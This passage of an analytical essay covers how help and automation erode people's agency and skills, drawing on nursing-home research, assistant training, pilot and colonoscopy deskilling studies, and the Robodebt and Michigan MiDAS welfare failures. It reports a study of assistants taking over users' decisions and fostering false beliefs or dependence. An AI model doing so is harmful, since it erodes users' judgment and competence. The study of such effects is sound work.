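Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents two, two and a half, and three and a half years after the experiment. Those who had benefited at first had declined sharply once the visits ended, while the others had stayed about the same. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents could credit themselves for their improvement and carry on, whereas Schulz's had depended on a visitor who stopped coming. With roughly ten people in each group, a few illnesses could have produced much of this pattern. Still, the results suggest that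 giving people control during a pilot scheme and then taking it away could harm them.

### Is passivity learned?

Baltes and colleagues discussed their findings in terms of learned helplessness, the passivity that follows events one can't control. The idea came from an experiment that Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967. They gave electric shocks to dogs in harnesses. Some dogs could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Each of these had a partner that received the same shocks but couldn't stop them. The researchers later put each dog in a box where it could escape shocks by jumping a low barrier. Most of the dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks lay down and took the new ones, while those that had pressed the panel soon learned to jump.

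Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In "Learned Helplessness at Fifty" (2016), they wrote that they had got this backwards. Decades of research, much of it on rats, had convinced them that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events, produced by a cluster of cells in the brainstem. Animals instead learn that they have control. Part of the prefrontal cortex detects control and quiets the brainstem cells. When researchers switched that part off in rats that could stop the shocks, the rats later behaved as if they had been helpless. Animals that have had control are less likely to give up when they later face something they can't change.

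If this applies to people, a society could make children passive without teaching them to be, simply by bringing them up without the chance to find out that their actions change anything. Removing the causes of helplessness would not fix this unless they also had some early experience of success.

Experiments with electric shocks are very different from a society that makes everyone comfortable. A 1972 experiment with pigeons is closer in one respect, because the birds received something they liked. Birds that had been getting free grain were slower to learn to peck for it than birds that had worked for theirs, and the researchers asked whether this was "learned laziness". Others disputed the label because habits the birds formed while waiting for grain could also explain the delay.

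The woman with the blouse isn't helpless in Seligman and Maier's sense either, because waiting brings the aide every time. Baltes later stressed this difference, arguing that residents can use dependent behaviour to control when they have company. To change the habit, an aide would therefore have to offer the woman company on the mornings when she dressed herself, as well as holding back on the mornings when she waited.

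### Depending on someone willingly

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, gives a fuller account of what help can damage. It holds that to do well, people need autonomy (acting willingly, for reasons they accept), competence (being able to do things effectively) and relatedness (being close to other people). In the nursing-home loop, the woman gives up some competence for some relatedness, which may be sensible if the ward offers no other company.

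People can have autonomy in this sense while receiving a great deal of help. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* combined studies of care homes and found that residents had better physical and psychological well-being where they experienced autonomy, and worse where they felt controlled. Residents with more autonomy were also more willing to rely on staff. They told researchers that this depended on "how the nurses are", including their facial expressions and whether they took an interest.

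People have begun to describe their use of AI in similar terms. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent. They associated dependence with constant use, saving effort and handing tasks over, and some described feeling less able or less confident. Milton and colleagues argue that delegation can reduce autonomy, fading abilities can reduce competence, and turning to a chatbot for emotional support can affect relatedness. However, those who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, so it is unclear what either the self-reports or the questionnaires measure.

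### Why an assistant may help too much

Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies and say which is better. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Developers now also use other methods, but human ratings still play a large part.

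People rate a reply before they can see its later effects. Suppose a man asks for help with a difficult letter to his sister. He would give a finished letter 8 out of 10, and he would give a 6 to a slower reply that asks what he wants her to understand and helps him write the letter himself. If the slower reply also made each of his next ten letters half a point better, it would be worth 11 to him. But he rates it today, so training favours the finished letter. The nursing-home aide has much the same incentive to dress residents instead of helping them dress themselves, because she can see a dressed resident at breakfast but can't see the stiff fingers that resident will have next year.

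In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, and a larger model rated the rest from none to severe for three risks: that users would come away with false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the assistant, or let it decide and act for them in personal matters.

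Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Severe and moderate cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software, which accounted for roughly 40% of use. Some users had the assistant write dozens of romantic messages in a row and sent them nearly unchanged. About one conversation in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values, often regret over a message the assistant had drafted.

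Most users in the worrying conversations had asked for this kind of help. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, except when users visibly regretted what they had done. The researchers then tested a preference model on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. Picking the replies that the model scored highest made little difference to how often the assistant took over. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't strongly encourage assistants to take over, but does little to stop them.

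These rates are approximate. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but on a scale of only four levels. Users who regretted a message rarely had reason to come back and say so. More importantly for passivity, the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone who asked for one script in March needed a script for everything by December, as Baltes's loop would predict.

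### Measuring a person's power to act

Instead of relying on approval, designers could make the user's ability to act one of the system's goals. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that following people's intentions will not protect this ability, because the system helps to shape those intentions. A system designed to satisfy a person can succeed by narrowing what that person wants. In their simulations, an AI system could drastically change people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They suggest scoring a system's effects on future agency separately from its usefulness, and setting fixed limits on how far it may influence people's values.

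To do this, a developer needs something to measure. One candidate is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005 as

E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is what a person does, S′ is the situation that results, and I is the amount of information the action carries about the result. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If the outcome of every action is fully predictable, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can produce. A woman in a wheelchair who can reach four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If a robot parks in front of two of the doors, she has 1 bit. If it instead clears the way to four more rooms, she can reach eight and has 3 bits.

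This approach is attractive because the robot can help without knowing which room she wants. "AvE: Assistance via Empowerment" (Du and colleagues, 2020) used the idea in an assistant that helped people land a simulated spacecraft without guessing their goal. "Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans" (Ellis and colleagues, 2025) applied it to programming, with an assistant that filled in predictable code and stopped where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a test with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant 78% of the time to one that offered more. The study was small and covered only one kind of work, but it suggests that people don't always favour the assistant that does the most.

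Counting the outcomes a person can reach is a crude way to measure power, because access to a broom cupboard counts as much as access to a kitchen. People who marry or take a vow give up options on purpose, and an assistant that protected their options would advise them not to. An assistant working to empower one person can also sharply reduce what someone else is able to do, as Yang and colleagues showed in simple simulated worlds in "When Empowerment Disempowers" (2025).

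Measuring empowerment can also miss passive dependence. If the robot will push the woman's chair anywhere she asks, she can reach every room and her empowerment is high, even if her arms waste away. Measuring what she could do without the robot would reveal the loss. But the same test would count against spectacles and lifts, which people depend on and are much better off having. A useful measure would have to distinguish a tool she can count on from a provider that might withdraw its help. Whether she can count on the robot depends on who controls it as well as on how it behaves.

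Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating agency for everyone would take an unmanageable amount of computation. They also want to shift more of the judgment about what preserves human agency from people to AI systems. Their proposal has the same weakness as Russell's, because the machine still decides when to help.

### When refusing help is the mistake

Disability activists have long objected to the idea that independence means doing things unaided. A man who dresses in fifteen minutes with help and then leaves for work is more independent than one who spends two hours dressing himself and is then too tired to go out. In their view, it matters that he directs the help. An aide trained to withhold it could harm him while believing she was supporting his independence.

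The same objection applies to software. A widow who asks an assistant to fill in a tax form may not want to learn about tax, and one that teaches her anyway treats her as a pupil. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and they count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need it to understand the world or to act on their values. They add that putting empowerment ahead of immediate safety could be dangerous for someone in acute crisis.

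Christian's question of when a carer should refuse is easier to answer if the person has already said what she wants. An assistant could ask whether she wants to learn a task or just have it done, keep to her answer, and let her change it at any time. This respects her choice, but it doesn't help Christian's compulsive gambler. It also relies on people noticing when an arrangement no longer suits them. Baltes's residents might well have asked for help with their buttons, and nobody on the ward was likely to ask later whether they still wanted it.

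## How skill and attention fade when machines do the work

A nursing-home resident who stops buttoning her blouse can usually count on an aide to do it. But people who supervise an aircraft or a chemical plant have to take over when the automatic controls fail, and by then they may have forgotten how. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

Engineers often automate a job because they think the operator is slow and unreliable. They automate the parts they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and step in when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then in the other. Bainbridge argued that after years of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a novice again.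 The operator also has to take over when the plant is already malfunctioning, which requires more skill than ordinary running did.

Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over in an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the experience of those watching the automated plants of her day, who had once run plants by hand.

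Watching a machine is itself a hard job. Even a motivated person can closely watch a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person watching can't check those decisions as they happen. Officials who approve machine decisions face the same difficulty.

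### Forgetting, never learning and not checking

Deskilling usually means losing a skill because a machine now does the task. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes this as the easiest loss to deal with. Teachers can see that the person used to perform better, and they can bring back the practice. Trainees who have had the machine from the start may never learn the skill. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls this "never-skilling". It is harder to detect because there is no earlier performance to compare against.

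Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it is usually right. A complacent person may still have the skill but isn't using it. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated engine display while handling two other flying tasks. People caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

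*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) counts people as deskilled if, after a period of using a machine, they make worse decisions without it than they would have if they had never had it. By this standard, a student who learns something with AI but would have learned more without it is deskilled. The measure therefore requires a comparison group, and it can't distinguish forgetting from never learning.

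A simple model shows how the two could unfold over time:

next year's skill = 0.9 × this year's skill + 0.1 × practice

A skill of 1 means full competence, and a practice of 1 means doing the task as often as before automation. In this example, a machine takes over most of the work and practice falls to 0.2. The model is only an illustration, and no study has measured the 0.9 or the 0.1 it uses.

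| Years | Veteran with practice of 0.2 | Newcomer with practice of 0.2 | Newcomer with full practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

The veteran's skill falls towards 0.2, while the newcomer's rises towards the same level. After five years, a workplace full of veterans could still cope with a breakdown fairly well, but its newcomers would have learned almost nothing. Even if the veteran then went back to full practice, her skill would reach only 0.81 after five more years.

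### Pilots

The model treats all skills alike, but pilots seem to forget some much faster than others. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots until they were proficient and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found a similar pattern when they tested 16 working airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering guidance switched off, and none practised the older kind of radio navigation. Most could still steer well enough, but they had more trouble working out their position without a map display, deciding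 what to do next or recognising a failed instrument. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of about 4,700 feet.

The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying, and 7% when they flew with neither autopilot nor guidance. Those whose minds wandered more under automation also tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This suggests that paying attention to the machine's work may be a form of practice, but the evidence is weak because there were only 16 pilots.

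In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This seems to contradict Casner and colleagues' finding about steering, but they counted only large errors, such as being more than 10 knots or 300 feet off, whereas *Flying the Needles* averaged how far pilots strayed from the ideal path. Pilots could lose some precision and still pass Casner's test. Long-haul pilots may also differ from short-haul pilots in ways unrelated to practice.

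Pilots don't always notice when their flying skills fade. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. On every manoeuvre they performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, though they believed they were still highly skilled.

Lacking the skill to take over from a machine can be fatal. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The accident may therefore be stronger evidence that pilots were never taught this skill than that they lost it by relying on the autopilot.

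### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The most discussed evidence about AI and experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced and 22.4% of 648 after.

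The study compared two periods, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. One of those measures supports this argument, because the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change. But the other, the average number of adenomas per examination, fell by about a fifth, which is consistent with a loss of skill, though it could be chance.

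A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but this was no better than before AI once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

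The results may differ because the Polish doctors still had the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the harm may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have developed a habit of looking less carefully, which is closer to complacency than to deskilling. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

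There is little other evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. It identifies how training with AI affects later unaided work as the priority for future research.

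### Learning with an AI assistant

Students and programmers are easier to study, because researchers can decide at random who gets the AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand students, to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that gave hints, or only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice than those without AI, and about the same in the exam.

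*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the full solution on request. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to supervise AI-written code. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The researchers think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

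AI may also affect whether people keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults, two on fractions and one on reading. In the first, some participants could use GPT-5 for 12 problems, then lost access to it without warning for the last three. On those last problems, they solved 57% and skipped 20%, while participants who had worked without AI throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

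The first experiment exaggerated the gap, because the researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the early problems, and AI helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test they took before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Participants also received the same pay whether or not their answers were right, so they lost no money by giving up. People with more at stake, such as a student facing an exam or an engineer dealing with a flood, might try harder.

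In these studies, the results depended heavily on how people used the AI. In the second fractions experiment, participants who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where how well people learned the skill was more closely related to how much they still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked only for hints may have been keener to learn.

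| Study | People tested | AI or automation assigned at random? | Exposure before the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | 16 pilots | No | Years of flying |
| *Flying the Needles* | 126 pilots | No | Years of flying |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors | No | Up to about three months |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors | No | Months |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 students | Yes, by class | Four sessions, with an exam after each |
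| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Yes | Up to 35 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 adults | Yes | Under 15 minutes |

There is good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI gives them the answers. The evidence that years of using AI erode existing skills is much weaker, because the randomised trials are short and none of the longer studies is randomised.

### Does the mind fade after retirement?

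Retirees give up the mental demands of a job all at once, and researchers can follow them for years. In "Mental Retirement" (2010), Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and eleven other European countries. In one test, people had to recall a list of ten words immediately and again a few minutes later. Scores were lower in countries where people retired earlier.

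Poor memory can lead people to retire, so Rohwedder and Willis tested whether retirement itself harms memory by using differences in national pension ages, which don't depend on any one person's memory. They concluded that early retirement does considerable harm. They also suggested that workers who expect to retire soon have less reason to keep their minds sharp. A young person who expected never to work might have even less.

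Later studies found less harm. Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello (2013) showed that pension age varied with schooling, which affects memory in old age, and that much of the apparent effect disappeared when they took schooling into account. Norma Coe and colleagues (2012) used early-retirement offers from American employers and found no clear harm to white-collar workers and perhaps some benefit to manual workers. Baowen Xue and colleagues (2018) followed 3,433 British civil servants before and after they retired. Their memory for words declined 38% faster after retirement, but their reasoning and verbal fluency did not decline faster.

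The effect therefore seems real for some kinds of memory, but smaller than the first study suggested and dependent on the job. A clerk who retires may lose mental exercise that a labourer never got at work. None of these studies can show what happens to people who never had a job.

### What slows the loss

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. The results for short-haul pilots support this, although none of these studies assigned pilots to a practice schedule and measured the outcome. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on ordinary flights, and that some pilots avoid it because they fear the flight recorder will show them deviating from normal limits. Simulators help, but mistakes matter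 less in them than in a real cockpit, where pilots also face fatigue, traffic and surprise.

Another approach is to make people attempt a task before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two similar methods on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with AI advice. People followed bad advice less often under these methods, but they disliked them, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy thinking hard. This is evidence that the methods reduce complacency, but it doesn't show that people kept a skill for longer. The effort people make may matter more than whether they try the task first. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who scored highest (86%) had the AI write the code first and then questioned it until they understood the code. That score comes from only a handful of people, because the 26 in the AI group were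 divided among six styles of use.

Hints have the strongest support, because in the Turkish trial the hint-giving version avoided the ordinary chatbot's harm, though it brought no gain in the exam. Teachers had also given that version correct solutions and common mistakes, so the hints were not the only difference. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them rely on the system more, and other work in which people found ways around the restriction.

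In a randomised experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 people practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers on request. Between problems, some participants saw messages about how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their learning. These messages cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half and raised the odds of success in a later test without help by about 50%. That would raise an even chance of solving a problem to 60%. Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer without much help and only one if they had asked for the solution, but the points made no detectable difference. The test came in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would start to ignore such messages after a month.

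### When losing a skill does no harm

Hardly anyone can shoe a horse or find a square root by hand, and few people mind. A reliable machine can free people to learn something more useful, and earlier fears about lost skills have often been exaggerated. Aimee Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that calculators did not harm students' mathematical skills, even on tests taken without them.

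The Polish study can even support the view that a loss of unaided skill is sometimes worth accepting. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If AI adds those 8 percentage points when it is on, and doctors' reliance on it lowers their detection rate by 6 points when it is off, patients would be better off on average as long as the software ran in more than about 43% of examinations. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different doctors.

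The average is a poor guide if many machines fail together. When one hospital's software breaks down, doctors elsewhere can still help. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures could spread if essential institutions share the same models and infrastructure. Operators also get less practice at a reliable plant than at one with problems every day, so, as Bainbridge pointed out, the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

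Another machine could serve as the backup, and sometimes only a machine can react in time. Bainbridge gave the example of a nuclear reactor that can fail within seconds, too fast for a person to work out what is happening. She thought such a process needed a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if no such response was possible and a failure would be unacceptable. For slower failures, a second AI system from a different developer would help if the first had a fault, but it would help less if both relied on the same data centre or power supply. A second system would also leave people just as dependent on machines.

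To be able to recover, a society would still need some people, but not everyone, to know how to run water, power, food supply and basic medical care at a reduced level until the machines came back. Suppose a water company has 100 engineers and enough manual work to keep 20 of them in full practice. In the simple model, sharing the work equally would bring everyone's skill down towards 0.2, while giving it all to 20 engineers would keep them at 1 and the others would forget. If running the plant by hand required a skill of 0.7, only the second plan would leave anyone able to do it.

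Societies already prepare for rare emergencies by keeping a small group of people trained, such as firefighters and military reservists. But relying on a small group of experts would do little to make everyone else less passive, and it would give those experts a great deal of leverage.

A society that can keep its water running may still be unable to change who runs it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing over authority becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have lost every realistic way of getting it back. To keep that option open, a society would need people who did not work for the provider and who understood the machines well enough to test them, explain their faults to the public and design an alternative. Those people would need somewhere to learn the work, and companies may stop providing it. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that companies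 can mistake AI's output for proof that they no longer need skilled staff, cut the junior posts where people learn, and discover what they have lost only when something breaks. The argument is conceptual, but the fall in hiring of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI makes it a practical concern.

People can recover a lost skill if they still have the books and teachers. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Sailors had used the method for centuries and knew when they might need it. Learning to run a newer system by hand would be harder, especially if no human had ever done it.

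## When machines run welfare and people cannot answer back

People whose income depends on a government computer can't switch it off and carry on by hand, as a pilot or doctor often can. They have to convince the agency that the computer is wrong, often while the agency is taking money from them. In the 2010s, Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all used software to look for overpaid benefits, and each wrongly pursued tens of thousands of people or more. The software was simple by today's standards, and the people pursued could still vote, sue and talk to journalists. People in a caretaker structure might have none of these options, so the three cases probably understate the danger.

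### Australia's false debts

Australians who work part-time or casually while on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's income. The tax office had only the totals that employers had reported for longer periods. From 2015 the Department of Human Services spread these totals evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what each person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain why. If they didn't reply, or their explanation didn't satisfy the department, it assumed they had been overpaid and demanded the money back. The judge Emilios Kyrou explained in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024) that most cases ran from start to finish without human involvement, hence the nickname Robodebt.

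Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the next 13, and claims a benefit only while she is out of work. The benefit in this example is 600 dollars a fortnight for someone with no income, and falls by half of anything she earns above 200 dollars. (The real rates were different.)

| Per fortnight | While working | While out of work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | 2,000 | 0 |
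| What the department assumed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit due if she had earned 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | 400 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to 5,200. The department also assumed recipients were at fault and added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring the demand to 5,720. She reported her income truthfully every time and owes nothing. The department's own reasoning also implied that she was underpaid by 200 in each fortnight she worked, but the department looked only for overpayments.

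The method would have given the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford, a social security expert, analysed the government's data and found that hardly any recipients who earned money had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter, his university's magazine.

Averaging also moved the burden of proof to recipients. Under the older system, officials investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year by hand and could ask employers for records. The automated scheme could send that many notices in a week, and recipients had to find evidence of their income themselves, sometimes from as far back as 2010.

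The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's class-action ruling in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and hired private debt collectors. These figures count debts that had no legal basis and don't measure how often the amounts were wrong. Some of the people had been overpaid, and proper recalculations showed that they owed at least as much as the government had taken.

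Many people told the court about financial hardship, anxiety and the shame of being called cheats, and some described suicidal thoughts or a relative's suicide. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia approved a later settlement that includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt had materially contributed.

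### Why it took more than four years to stop

In late 2014, before the scheme began, the government's own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that officials would assess income the same way as before.

Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and those who did often won, but a win cancelled only their own debt. Between 2016 and 2022, Kyrou reports, the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in about 114. But it heard these cases in private and did not publish the decisions. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, did not tell the tribunal about his ruling in later cases, and kept using averaging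 and sending letters to other recipients. In 2018 an internal recommendation advised against challenging another decision because this would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog that investigates complaints about federal agencies, also failed, concluding in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had deliberately misled that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission judged both acts to be serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. It cleared four others, including the minister who had approved developing the proposal.

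In 2019, a legal aid organisation took one woman's case to the Federal Court. The department cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. The organisation then brought a second case. In September, the government's most senior legal adviser concluded that aspects of the averaging process were unlawful, and in November the government conceded the case.

Even then, the public did not know how much officials had known. The judge who approved the first settlement in 2021, worth A$112 million, saw little evidence that ministers or officials had knowingly broken the law, and thought it more likely that they had blundered than conspired. A new government took office in 2022 and set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. The commission released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and the lawyers used them to negotiate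 the second settlement. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. The last payments are due in 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

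### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

After the 2008 recession, Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and auditors thought it had overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired contractors to build software to catch fraud, as Carr recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). From October 2013 to August 2015, the software, called MiDAS, handled many cases without human review. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it searched for discrepancies, determined whether a claimant had committed fraud, and then began to seize tax refunds and wages.

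The software used logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules. It determined that people had committed fraud if they failed to return a questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency sent many of the questions to online accounts, and a lawsuit alleged that people never saw them, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Someone who had found a job and stopped logging in could be labeled a fraudster without knowing she had been sent any questions.

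Michigan made the same mistake as Australia. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks, so a person who worked in April and claimed benefits in June seemed to have worked in June. This error accounted for 72% of the reversals at one stage of a later review, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

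The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the final count in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the findings the software had made alone and 44% of those that an investigator had also handled. The often quoted error rate of 93%, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an early check of only some of the cases. The agency says most of the people it cleared of fraud had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. This distinction mattered because a fraud finding carried penalties of up to four times the original amount.

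Those figures also show how little the right to appeal achieved. People had appealed in only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of all fraud findings. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that a state audit found judges upheld the agency in just 8% of misrepresentation cases. Not appealing was poor evidence of guilt, since the agency later reversed about 44,000 of the uncontested findings, or 70%.

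The investigators may have had the more plausible cases, so we can't tell from the gap between 44% and 85% how much they improved on the software. Still, their record shows that a person could review a file and leave a false accusation in place. Automation complacency and heavy caseloads may be part of the reason.

The agency let the software decide alone until August 2015. By then, people had lost homes and cars and gone bankrupt. Some still fail credit checks. A federal judge halted collection in January 2017 until staff had reviewed each case. The agency refunded more than $20 million after its review, and about 3,000 people shared a further $20 million in a settlement that did not become final until January 2024.

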